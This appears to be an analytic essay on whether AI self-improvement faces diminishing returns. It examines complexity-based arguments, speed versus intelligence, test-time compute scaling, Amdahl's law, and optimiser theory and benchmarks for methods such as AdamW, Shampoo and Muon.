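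These are correlations, and computing power was growing at the same time as everything else. But diminishing returns appear in five very different fields, so they are hard to dismiss as a peculiarity of one game. This evidence supports Naam and Felten on the general pattern.

However, this pattern depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. Walsh notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear when measured on a logarithmic scale. Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Ten times more computing therefore multiplies a chess program's odds against its earlier version by about four, and a hundred times more multiplies them by about 16. Measured in odds, performance grows roughly as the 0.6 power of computing, so returns diminish much more slowly than they would under logarithmic growth.

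Neither scale is correct in general. For self-improvement, the relevant scale is how fast a system can do AI research, which is why Baumbart's definition is good. We can't infer from chess ratings whether a better AI would do that research slightly faster or many times faster, because that depends on the research itself.

### From hard problems to small consequences

Naam's essays move quickly from hard problems to the conclusion that AI will not change the world suddenly. Gwern filled in the missing steps, which run roughly as follows:

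1. Most of the tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are in hard complexity classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. An agent can solve problems in those classes only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards.
5. Slightly larger rewards have only small long-term consequences.
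6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, all of them together do too.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers each of premises 1 to 5 questionable or false. He also disputes the assumption in step 7 that many small effects cannot add up to a large one. Premises 1 to 3 are about how hard real tasks are. A theorem about exact answers in the worst case may still allow good approximate answers in ordinary cases, so these premises still need testing against the theorems and against practice. The premises about rewards and consequences can be tested without first settling how hard real tasks are.

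### Are the rewards small?

Premise 4 is the weakest. Oil exploration shows steeply diminishing returns to computing, but Thompson and colleagues estimate that drilling one onshore well costs about $5 million to $8 million, so a company gains a great deal from fewer dry holes. They also cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth more than $30 billion a year to the US economy, so even an improvement of a third of a degree could be valuable.

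Small differences matter even more in competition. Gwern mentions horse races won by a fraction of a second, and shipping companies with profit margins of a few per cent, which would gain a major advantage by removing the last 1% or 2% of waste from their routes.

His main calculation is about chess. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at about 2882, and the program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If we ignore draws, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time.

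The calculation is right, but a 476-point lead is not a small advantage. By Thompson and colleagues' estimate, gaining that much would take about 90 times more computing power. A fairer test is a player who wins 55% of games, which corresponds to only about 40% more computing power. That player wins a five-game match 59% of the time, a 101-game match about 84% of the time, and a 1,001-game match more than 99.9% of the time. So a small edge can become decisive if the contest is long enough and the winner takes most of the prize.

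This is a strong reply to the claim that complexity theory implies AI will have little effect on the world, but a weaker reply to the claim that self-improvement will slow down. A narrow advantage can be enough to beat an opponent, but an AI system searching for a better optimiser needs each improvement to be large enough to help with the next search.

Gwern's comparison of animal brains has the same limitation. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a human about 86 billion, 113 times as many. Each extra neuron may well have added less than the one before, and humans still took over the planet. That shows a larger brain can bring a large advantage despite diminishing returns. But humans did not take over by redesigning their brains, so the comparison is not evidence that intelligence speeds up its own improvement.

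### Do small advantages accumulate?

Self-improvement does involve another kind of accumulation, because research consists of long chains of steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a simple formula for this. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. The longest task that it can finish with probability s is therefore about

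H = ln s / ln p.

When s is one half, a model that gets 99% of steps right can complete a task of about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete about 693. An accuracy gain of less than one percentage point therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer, though the gain would barely show on a benchmark of single steps.

The effect is large only when the model is already reliable. Going from 50% to 60% accuracy lengthens the feasible task from one step to about 1.4 steps. The formula also assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself, and neither assumption held in the researchers' tests.

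In one experiment, language models were given a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and had to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model's chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models lasted longer, but increasing size did not remove this effect. Models that reasoned before answering did not show it, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

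Sinha and colleagues' result counts against premise 5, since a slight gain in reliability can turn a system that assists with a research project into one that completes it. However, their task was simple addition. Research also requires good ideas, without which even a perfectly reliable system would make no progress.

Gwern describes a related way for small gains to compound. If scientific output is the product of several factors, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity, a 10% improvement in each of seven factors nearly doubles the output. Because the factors multiply, a bottleneck in one can also cancel the gains in the others.

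### Copies and hardware

Gwern's other main objection is that Naam's argument assumes that resources are fixed. Naam observes that a given amount of computation produces a smaller increase in intelligence each time. Equivalently, each increase needs more computation, so further improvement depends on whether the AI can get it. Training a world-class Go player takes 15 years or more, and only a tiny fraction of the children who start reach that level, whereas anyone with enough computers can copy the program AlphaZero.

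The novelist William Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, accepted Naam's case against a sudden takeoff but thought that copying AIs would still transform the world. He imagined a first human-level AI that needs 10,000 computers. Testing 1,000 ideas for improving itself, at 12 hours each to train and check, would take 1.4 years, and the AI would be too big for many tests to run at once. But if hardware kept improving at its past rate, the same AI would run on 100 computers after ten years and on one after twenty. By then there could be a civilisation of such AIs, even if none had become more intelligent.

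Hertling's calculation rightly accounts for the time experiments take. But the delay he calculates comes from running tests in series on scarce hardware, so an algorithm that needed less computation for training would shorten it. More efficient algorithms also let more copies run on the same chips.

How far can copies rescue self-improvement in Naam's model? Suppose that each copy adds its full share of design effort, which is generous, since large teams waste effort on coordination. The number of copies needed to make the next AI twice as intelligent as its designer is then:

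| Step | Cost grows as I² | Cost grows as eᴵ |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 to level 4 | 2 | about 4 |
| Level 4 to level 8 | 4 | about 100 |
| Level 8 to level 16 | 8 | about 150,000 |
| Level 16 to level 32 | 16 | about 670 billion |

If difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, an AI can keep doubling its intelligence by doubling the number of copies each time. Better hardware, bigger budgets or more efficient software could all supply those copies for a while. If difficulty grows exponentially, the number of copies needed soon becomes unattainable. Gwern's reply on resources therefore refutes the version of the argument that Naam worked through in most detail, but leaves the exponential version largely intact.

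### What is left of diminishing returns

Neither these replies nor any other work has shown that Naam's central observation, that each step towards greater intelligence may take more work than the last, must be false. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for rapid self-improvement relies on assumptions about growth that lack enough support. Walsh quotes Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who gave another reason to expect progress to get harder. Allen thought that as scientists go deeper into a natural system such as the mind, they need ever more specialised knowledge to describe it. He called this the "complexity brake", and it could slow AI research even if none of the computational problems involved were NP-hard.

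Self-improvement may also have real ceilings, though not for the reason in Naam's table. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from the limits of a particular technology. The best possible neural network might be far less intelligent than the best system that could run on the same amount of compute, so self-improvement could stall there until someone found a different approach. The paper also concludes that growth towards a vertical asymptote, where modelled capability becomes infinite at a finite date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply.

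Naam's stronger claim, that rising difficulty rules out a takeoff, does not hold. The outcome depends on how steeply the difficulty rises, whether each system builds on earlier work, and how fast the supply of computing power and AI copies grows, none of which complexity theory determines. If AI research got exponentially harder with each step, that would matter a great deal, but Naam supports this possibility by analogy with the travelling salesman problem and quantum chemistry. He does not show that improving a training algorithm requires solving such problems exactly.

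## The case that efficiency buys only speed

One can accept that AI systems will find more efficient algorithms and still doubt that this makes them more intelligent. If a new algorithm gives the same answers with a tenth of the compute, a computer can produce them ten times faster, but the answers are no better. On this view, an AI system that kept finding such algorithms would do the same thinking faster but never solve a problem that had been beyond it.

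### The fast-thinking dog

The best-known argument for this view comes from a thought experiment in Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. Walsh used it to object to runaway self-improvement, arguing that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He also quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

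Vinge himself thought that speed alone could be dangerous. He called a human-level mind running very fast "weak superhumanity", and imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that in a few years of the prisoner's time, or a minute or two of the captors' time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He also made an exception for a dog's mind that someone had cleverly rewired before speeding it up. This exception is relevant because a new algorithm is a form of rewiring, even if its inventor only wanted to save compute.

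Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that nobody has done the experiment. He thought a dog might learn to play decent chess given thousands of years of training, since its brain is a neural network very similar to ours. He compared the dog's brain to Intel's 286 processor, which is too slow to recognize live speech but could if it ran faster. But a faster 286 could do this only because programmers have already written the software. We don't know whether a dog's brain could ever learn the equivalent for chess.

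The dog seems to lack a way of thinking that gets closer to good chess the longer it continues. Levin search, which tries every program, is at the other extreme because it lacks only speed. Existing AI systems are somewhere in between, and we can't tell where from the dog argument. That argument is also much weaker if the mind that runs faster is already human. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) makes this point about brain emulation, which means simulating a human brain on a computer.

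### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he traced to Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years of design work, and human-level AI systems take over the design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point speed would be infinite if physics allowed it, but the designers would be no more intelligent than at the start.

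The philosopher Chalmers thought that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion were logically independent but would work well together. In his example, each machine designs a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, which would take just under four years, the machines would be about 1,000 times faster and 2.6 times as intelligent.

He assumed, without arguing for it, that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence. He also showed that the argument for an explosion does not depend on the word "intelligence". It needs only some ability, such as programming, that makes a system proportionately better at building systems with the same ability. The question for self-improvement is therefore whether faster systems become better at AI research, regardless of whether we call that greater intelligence.

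In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considered who would notice a speed explosion. He imagined a society of simulated minds living in a simulated world. If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their world equally, the inhabitants notice no change unless they can see the real world, which seems to slow down. People outside see the society speed up until they can no longer follow it, so neither group observes an intelligence explosion.

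The result is different if only one side speeds up. A mind that runs faster than its surroundings has more time to think about each observation, so it should make better decisions, up to a limit set by how much information it has. If only the surroundings speed up, the mind gets more information for each decision but less time to think about it. An AI system that speeds up while doing research is mostly in the first situation, because its human colleagues and the physical world don't speed up with it.

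Hutter then asked whether the faster of two programs that always behave identically is more intelligent. He concluded only that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. He thought an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of computing power was implausible, even with better algorithms. That view counts against a purely software-driven takeoff, but he gave no calculation to support it.

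### What a very fast mind could do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took speed more seriously. He used the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. In a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulated brain running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book within seconds and write a doctoral thesis in half a day. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

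A large enough gain in speed could look like a difference in kind to someone without it. An example from Yudkowsky's MIRI reply to Chollet illustrates this, although he used it to make a different point. Someone in 1517 could not have recognised the design of a modern air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas is related to its pressure. People then had much the same brains as we do, but they lacked five centuries of further thought and experiment. At 10,000 times human speed, five centuries of thought takes 18 days. The experiments would take far longer, but whatever depended on thought alone would arrive within weeks.

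Speed can also create a new ability when there is a deadline. Sandberg (2018) gives the example of a weather forecast that used to take years to calculate and now takes hours. The calculation may be identical, but only the fast version finishes before the weather it predicts.

*Superintelligence 5*, a post written for a reading group on Bostrom's book, describes his two other forms of superintelligence. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice. Each form is directly good at different tasks, but Bostrom thought each could eventually create the others. If so, a fast human-level research team would not have to stay at human level, because it could use its extra time to design something better, which a fast dog could not do.

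### Is efficiency part of intelligence?

Some definitions of intelligence ignore compute altogether. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here μ is an environment, such as a game, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect to earn in it, and K(μ) is the environment's description length. The sum runs over all computable environments with limited rewards, and simpler ones get more weight. Compute does not appear in the formula, so two programs with identical behaviour get the same score even if one needs a billion times as much compute.

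Legg and Hutter considered resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not say its smaller brain made it more intelligent than the human. They contrasted their view with definitions such as Ray Kurzweil's, in which intelligence is the ability to use limited resources, including time, optimally to achieve goals, so a more efficient program is more intelligent.

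Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) also defines intelligence as a kind of efficiency, but compute is not what the learner has to save. In outline, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it gets during training. Generalisation difficulty measures how far test situations differ from what the system practised on. By this definition, if two learners start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition compares how efficiently systems use data, not the best performance they can reach. Chollet lists efficiency in compute, time and energy only as possible additions.

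Under both Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's, a program that does exactly the same thing with less compute is no more intelligent. This is the best support for the "only speed" view, but it applies only if the saved compute goes unused. Using that compute to make better decisions raises the system's score on Legg and Hutter's measure, and using it to learn more from each example can raise its score on Chollet's.

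### Three ways to spend the saving

Suppose a new algorithm cuts the compute for a task tenfold. The operator could then:

- get the same answers in a tenth of the time
- run ten copies at once
- train the system for ten times as long, or let it search ten times as long for each answer

Getting an answer faster doesn't make it better unless there is a deadline. Running more copies of an AI model can improve the result if there is a reliable way to recognise a good answer. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of at least one success. Extra attempts don't help if each has no chance of success, as with the dog. Copies of the same model also tend to make similar mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

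Copies are least useful when each step depends on the one before. *Superintelligence 5* points out that one person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact online ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching separately would be only a little quicker than one. In the comments, Phil Goetz went further, claiming that total scientific output does not depend on the number of scientists. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much. He had not put the analysis online, and others thought that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. The evidence is also weak because lists of "significant" advances may include a similar number for each period, however much scientists achieve.

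Longer training or search affects quality most directly. Training changes the model, which is why AlphaGo Zero was far stronger after three days of practice than after its first hour. Longer search leaves the model unchanged but can find a better answer, and chess players and AI researchers have measured how much better.

### Chess engines with more time

A chess engine with more time looks further ahead and sometimes finds a better move. The blog post *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023) reproduces tests of the engine Stockfish in which a 1% speed-up added 2.10 Elo points when each side had about ten seconds for the whole game, and 1.43 points when each had about a minute. The first two rows below extend these figures to larger speed-ups, assuming the same pattern holds. The third row comes from *Stockfish 8*, a computer chess forum thread.

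| Time per side for the whole game | Gain from doubling it | Expected score against the slower version |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 seconds | 146 Elo | 70% |
| About 1 minute | 100 Elo | 64% |
| About 2.5 to 5 minutes | 90 Elo | 63% |

The tests may have used different versions of Stockfish, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, they show that the same program plays better chess when it runs faster and uses the time saved, and that each doubling helps less than the one before.

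The blog post also compares parallel search with faster search. Running Stockfish on eight processor threads instead of one gained 327 Elo in ten-second games. But the eight-thread version lost by 66 Elo to a single thread given eight times as much time. Parallel search therefore gave 83% of the benefit of pure speed, which is impressive for a task where one line of analysis affects which others are worth exploring.

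The gains may eventually stop. In another forum thread, *Doubling of time control*, one participant extrapolated that doubling the time would stop helping the engine Komodo at a rating of about 3700 to 3800, because every game against itself would be a draw. He called this a "guesstimate". In the *Stockfish 8* match, 85% of the 3,000 games were already draws.

Part of this ceiling comes from chess itself, since no amount of thinking beats an opponent who makes no losing mistakes. Hutter's extreme case is noughts and crosses, where perfect play is so easy that extra speed is worthless. AI research has no opponent who can force a draw, so the chess results may understate what longer search could do for it. They may also overstate it, because a chess engine has the exact rules and can try out a move without running an experiment.

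### Language models with more time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so their thinking time can be measured in tokens, the words and word fragments they produce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a 2024 finding by Snell and colleagues that accuracy is approximately a × log(tokens) + b, where a and b are constants. Each doubling of thinking time therefore adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy, until returns fall off sharply at a level that depends on the task. The guide also reports that a smaller model with k times more thinking compute can match a model with k times more parameters. This counts against the "only speed" view, because most people would call a larger model better, not just faster.

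*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested where the gains from more thinking end. It gave two models with 32 billion parameters 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. With 500 tokens per problem, DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 28.2% and s1-32B solved 24.8%. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens per problem, 24 times as many, and then fell.

One possible reason, mentioned in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), is that a model that deliberates for too long can carry an early mistake through the rest of its reasoning. The paper also found that models write more on harder problems, so we can't judge the value of extra thinking by comparing a model's long answers with its short ones.

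*GIM* (2026) measured more recent models whose thinking time users can adjust. Moving from the low to the medium setting raised performance on spatial and intuitive tasks by 0.42 logits. On a typical question that a model had a 50% chance of answering correctly, that raises the chance to about 60%. The gain was 0.37 logits for quantitative reasoning and 0.31 for logical reasoning, but only 0.17 for constraint-satisfaction tasks, enough to go from 50% to 54%. GPT 5.4 Pro's highest setting scored 0.012 logits higher than the next setting down, well within the margin of error.

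Saved compute can therefore do more than make a model faster, because the model can use it to reach correct answers it would otherwise have missed. But each further saving adds fewer correct answers, and for any one model the gains can run out. Improving it further then requires better training or a better way to use the time, which is what Vinge meant by rewiring the dog.

### When part of the work cannot go faster

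Even if faster thinking improves research, thinking is only part of the work. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, argued that human brain power is probably the main factor limiting how fast civilisation develops. *Superintelligence 6* summarises the technology writer Kevin Kelly's opposing view that faster thought would not speed up progress much, because slower processes would soon hold it back. They could both be right if thinking is the bottleneck now but would stop being one after a large enough speed-up.

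Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for parallel computers, makes this precise. If a fraction f of a job cannot go faster, and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent thinking and programming and 20 spent waiting for a training run. If the thinking and programming were ten times faster, the project would take 8 + 20 = 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if they took no time at all, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed a factor of five.

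| Share that cannot go faster | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 1,000 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

The law is also a serious problem for the speed explosion that Chalmers described. Suppose that manufacturing chips takes 20% of each two-year design cycle, and that faster designers cannot shorten it. Successive cycles then take 2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 years, approaching 0.4 years. Speed eventually doubles about every five months, five times as often as before, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time. Sandberg warns that machinery that acts on the physical world may be hard to speed up because it responds slowly.

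Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part stays the same, but more efficient training algorithms can shorten it. In the 100-day project, a tenfold gain in training efficiency would cut the wait from 20 days to 2. Combined with thinking and programming ten times faster, it would cut the whole project to 10 days. In practice, developers may prefer to use the gain for bigger training runs, which would leave the wait unchanged. Better judgement could also shorten the wait. A system that could tell in advance which half of its planned experiments would fail could skip them and wait half as long, but working faster would not by itself give it that ability.

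## How much better optimisers save, and what proofs say about their limits

Optimisers are a good test of whether complexity limits stop AI systems from becoming more efficient, because mathematicians have proved limits on how fast an optimiser can work and researchers have measured how fast real ones are. The proofs rule out some improvements, but not the ones people have found so far, which cut the compute for training a language model by somewhere between a tenth and a half.

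### Gradient descent and acceleration

Gradient descent, the basis of the optimisers in common use, moves each parameter downhill in proportion to its slope. Write w for the model's parameters, L(w) for its error and ∇L(w) for the gradient, which is the list of all the slopes. The learning rate η is a small number that sets how far each step goes:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ)

A single learning rate, η, has to suit every direction, which is difficult when some directions are much steeper than others. Suppose the error is ½(10,000x² + y²), which is shaped like a valley with very steep sides and an almost flat floor. The slopes are 10,000x and y, so each step multiplies x by 1 − 10,000η and y by 1 − η. If η is above 0.0002, x moves further from zero at every step and training diverges. If η is 0.0001, x drops to zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 0.01% per step.

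The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which is 10,000 here. On any bowl-shaped problem with condition number κ, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate multiplies the error by at most 1 − 1/κ per step. Cutting the error to a millionth of its starting value therefore takes at most about κ × ln(1,000,000) steps, which is 10,000 × 13.8 = 138,000.

Momentum, which Boris Polyak introduced in 1964, adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one:

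vₜ₊₁ = βvₜ − η∇L(wₜ), wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + vₜ₊₁

Steps along the valley floor point the same way, so with β = 0.98 they can grow to 50 times their original length, while steps across the valley tend to alternate in direction and mostly cancel.

In 1983 Yurii Nesterov found a version with a much better guarantee. It calculates the gradient at the point where momentum is about to carry the parameters, instead of where they are now:

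yₜ = wₜ + β(wₜ − wₜ₋₁), wₜ₊₁ = yₜ − η∇L(yₜ)

With the right β, the error shrinks by a factor of about 1 − 1/√κ per step. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the example takes about 100 × 13.8, or 1,380 steps. This hundredfold saving requires one extra line of code and one extra stored copy of the parameters. The saving grows as the problem gets harder, reaching a thousandfold when κ is 1 million.

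### A proved limit and a way round it

In *Problem Complexity and Method Efficiency in Optimization* (English edition, 1983), Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin proved that no method can improve on this order if its only information about the error comes from gradients. For any such method, some bowl-shaped problem with condition number κ requires a number of steps proportional to √κ × ln(1/ε), where ε is the target accuracy.

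A simplified version of the proof, due to Nesterov, links the parameters in a chain, so that each one's slope depends only on its neighbours. If all the parameters start at zero, the first gradient gives information about only the first parameter, and each later gradient adds one more. After k steps the method has no information about parameters beyond the kth, although the correct answer involves the whole chain. With κ = 10,000, cutting the squared distance to the answer by a factor of a million takes at least 345 steps. A future gradient method could beat Nesterov's by a constant factor, but it could not reduce the growth in steps from √κ to something slower, such as the fourth root of κ.

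This bound counts gradients instead of computing time, so it doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP. It holds only for problems with more parameters than steps. Language models meet that condition, since they have billions of parameters and training takes perhaps a million steps.

Information about curvature gets round the bound. Newton's method divides the gradient by the matrix H of second derivatives:

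wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − H⁻¹∇L(wₜ)

In the valley example, this divides the slope in x by 10,000 and the slope in y by 1, and reaches the bottom in one step. The same is true for any perfect quadratic bowl, whatever its condition number.

That step takes a lot of memory and computation. For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, which would fill about two million terabytes. Solving the equations would take on the order of 10²⁷ operations, several times more than the training run of Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters. Curvature information is therefore useful only if an optimiser can approximate it with far less memory and computation.

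### Noisy gradients and uneven surfaces

Training a neural network is harder than finding the bottom of a bowl-shaped surface. The program estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, which makes the estimate noisy, and the error surface has many dips and flat regions. No known method can guarantee finding the lowest point efficiently on every such surface, so theorists usually aim for a point where the slope is at most ε.

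Arjevani, Carmon and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, proved that even this can take on the order of 1/ε⁴ noisy gradients, so halving the target slope ε takes 16 times as many. Plain stochastic gradient descent achieves that order, so no method using the same gradients can improve on it in the worst case. If the gradient for each example also changes smoothly as the parameters move, the order falls to 1/ε³, and halving the slope takes 8 times as many. A 2020 paper by several of the same researchers showed that noisy curvature information also gives 1/ε³, and that third and higher derivatives don't improve it further.

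How well do the assumptions fit real training?

| Assumption | Does neural-network training meet it? |
|---|---|
| Gradients are correct on average | Yes, if the program picks batches at random |
| The noise has limited variance | Roughly, though developers often cap unusually large gradients |
| Curvature stays below a fixed limit | No, it changes during training and depends on the learning rate |
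| The goal is a small slope | No, developers want a low error |
| The problem is the hardest of its kind | Probably not |

The mismatch over curvature is well documented. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) explains that when gradient descent uses a large learning rate η, curvature tends to rise until it is close to 2/η. Above that value, the error in the valley example grows without limit, whereas a neural network's error rises and falls over short periods but keeps falling over longer ones.

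The slope, or gradient, is also a poor measure of progress. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) recorded gradients while training language models with many optimisers. The gradients grew towards the end of training, as the learning rate fell, without any increase in the error. A theorem about how long it takes to reach a small gradient is therefore little help in predicting how long it takes to train a good model.

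Even where their assumptions hold, these bounds limit only the worst-case growth rate. They don't rule out constant-factor gains, such as halving the compute used for training. No theorem shows that training needs anywhere near as much compute as it uses now, or that large savings remain to be found.

### Adam, Shampoo and Muon

Today's optimisers correct for some of the curvature without calculating H. Adam, from 2014, does this separately for each parameter. It stores a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square. AdamW, the version most developers use, also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, which is known as weight decay:

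m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η(m/√v + λw)

(In practice, a tiny constant added to √v prevents division by zero.) Dividing by √v gives shorter steps to parameters with large slopes. This works well for the valley above, which runs along the y axis, but less well for a diagonal valley, because the parameters have to change together and Adam adjusts each one separately.

Shampoo, from 2018, takes account of how parameters vary together. Each layer's parameters form a matrix, and so do their gradients, G. Shampoo keeps running averages of two products, A for GGᵀ and B for GᵀG, which record how the rows and columns of the gradient are related. It then updates the layer in the direction A^(−1/4) G B^(−1/4). For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, the full curvature matrix would have 280 trillion entries, whereas A and B together have 34 million. The computation needed for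 these matrix powers still grows with the cube of the layer's width, as Qiu, Chen and colleagues note in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025). A later method, SOAP, uses Shampoo's statistics to choose better axes and then runs Adam along them.

Muon came from simplifying Shampoo. Any matrix is a combination of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. If Shampoo forgets its history and uses only the current gradient, its update keeps all of those directions but gives them equal strength. This is what it means to orthogonalise a matrix. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, turned this into a practical optimiser for the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. At each step, Muon:

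1. adds the new gradient to a running average M, as in ordinary momentum
2. sets X to M divided by its overall size, so that no singular value is above 1
3. replaces X with aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, five times in a row
4. subtracts X, multiplied by the learning rate, from the parameters.

The constants are a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Step 3 keeps the directions the same and changes each singular value s to as + bs³ + cs⁵. Suppose M has two directions with singular values of 0.995 and 0.1 after step 2. After five rounds they are about 0.70 and 0.71, so the direction that was ten times weaker now has about the same influence as the other. The procedure needs only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very quickly.

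| Optimiser | What it stores for each layer | Numbers stored for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Averages of the gradient and its square | 34 million |
| Shampoo with momentum | Average gradient, row and column statistics | 50 million |
| SOAP | Both of AdamW's averages, row and column statistics, two sets of axes | 101 million |
| Muon | Average gradient | 17 million |

In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) suggest that orthogonalising helps by stopping the model from learning along only a few dominant directions. In over 90% of the weight matrices, the strengths were more evenly spread in a model trained with Muon than in one trained with AdamW. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the even spread causes the faster learning. The orthogonalisation also doesn't need to be accurate. Using ten rounds of step 3 instead of five gave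 a result closer to the exact answer but didn't produce better models.

Muon is a simpler method that trains faster. It stores half as much as AdamW and doesn't need the statistics that make Shampoo demanding to run. It is more complicated in practice, because developers still use AdamW for some parameters, such as those that represent individual words. Large training runs also split each matrix across many chips, and Muon needs the whole matrix. *Dion* (2025) reports that Muon should in theory add 0.5% to the compute for a model of Llama 3's size, but that the true overhead was higher because existing software repeated so much work. NVIDIA more recently measured a slowdown of about 2% for Kimi K2, a very large Chinese model, and 4% for a model with 30 billion parameters.

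### How much compute Muon saves

Liu and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made the best-known claim for Muon. They trained models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, after searching for good AdamW settings at each size. Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same error, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9. They also trained two versions of a 16-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens. The Muon version solved 37% of the problems on a programming test and the AdamW version 29%, though their scores on a general knowledge test were almost equal.

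Wen and colleagues' 2025 study found much smaller savings. The researchers tested AdamW and ten rivals on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, with one to eight times the usual amount of training data. They tuned the settings one at a time until no further change helped. No rival beat the tuned AdamW by more than a factor of 1.4. For Muon and SOAP, that factor fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the Muon model did no better than AdamW's on standard tests, and adding Nesterov's look-ahead to Adam worked about as well as Muon. The researchers fitted curves to their results and predicted that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

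The gain did shrink for the methods they tested, but the shrinkage does not seem to be inherent in Muon. Qiu and colleagues argued that the best settings change with model size, and they derived rules for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay. With those rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a gain of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the gain quickly disappeared with the wrong rules.

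Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on the discouraging result, came to a similar view in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*. They confirmed that ordinary Muon gains only about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters, but traced this small gain to weight decay. Their fix, Hyperball, holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant, so that the learning rate alone controls how fast its direction changes. With Hyperball, Muon's gain at the same model size was 20% to 30%, and it increased with longer training.

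| Study | Largest model in the comparison | Muon's gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | 1.9 |
| Wen and colleagues (2025) | 1.2 billion | Up to 1.4, falling to 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 1.4 at all sizes |
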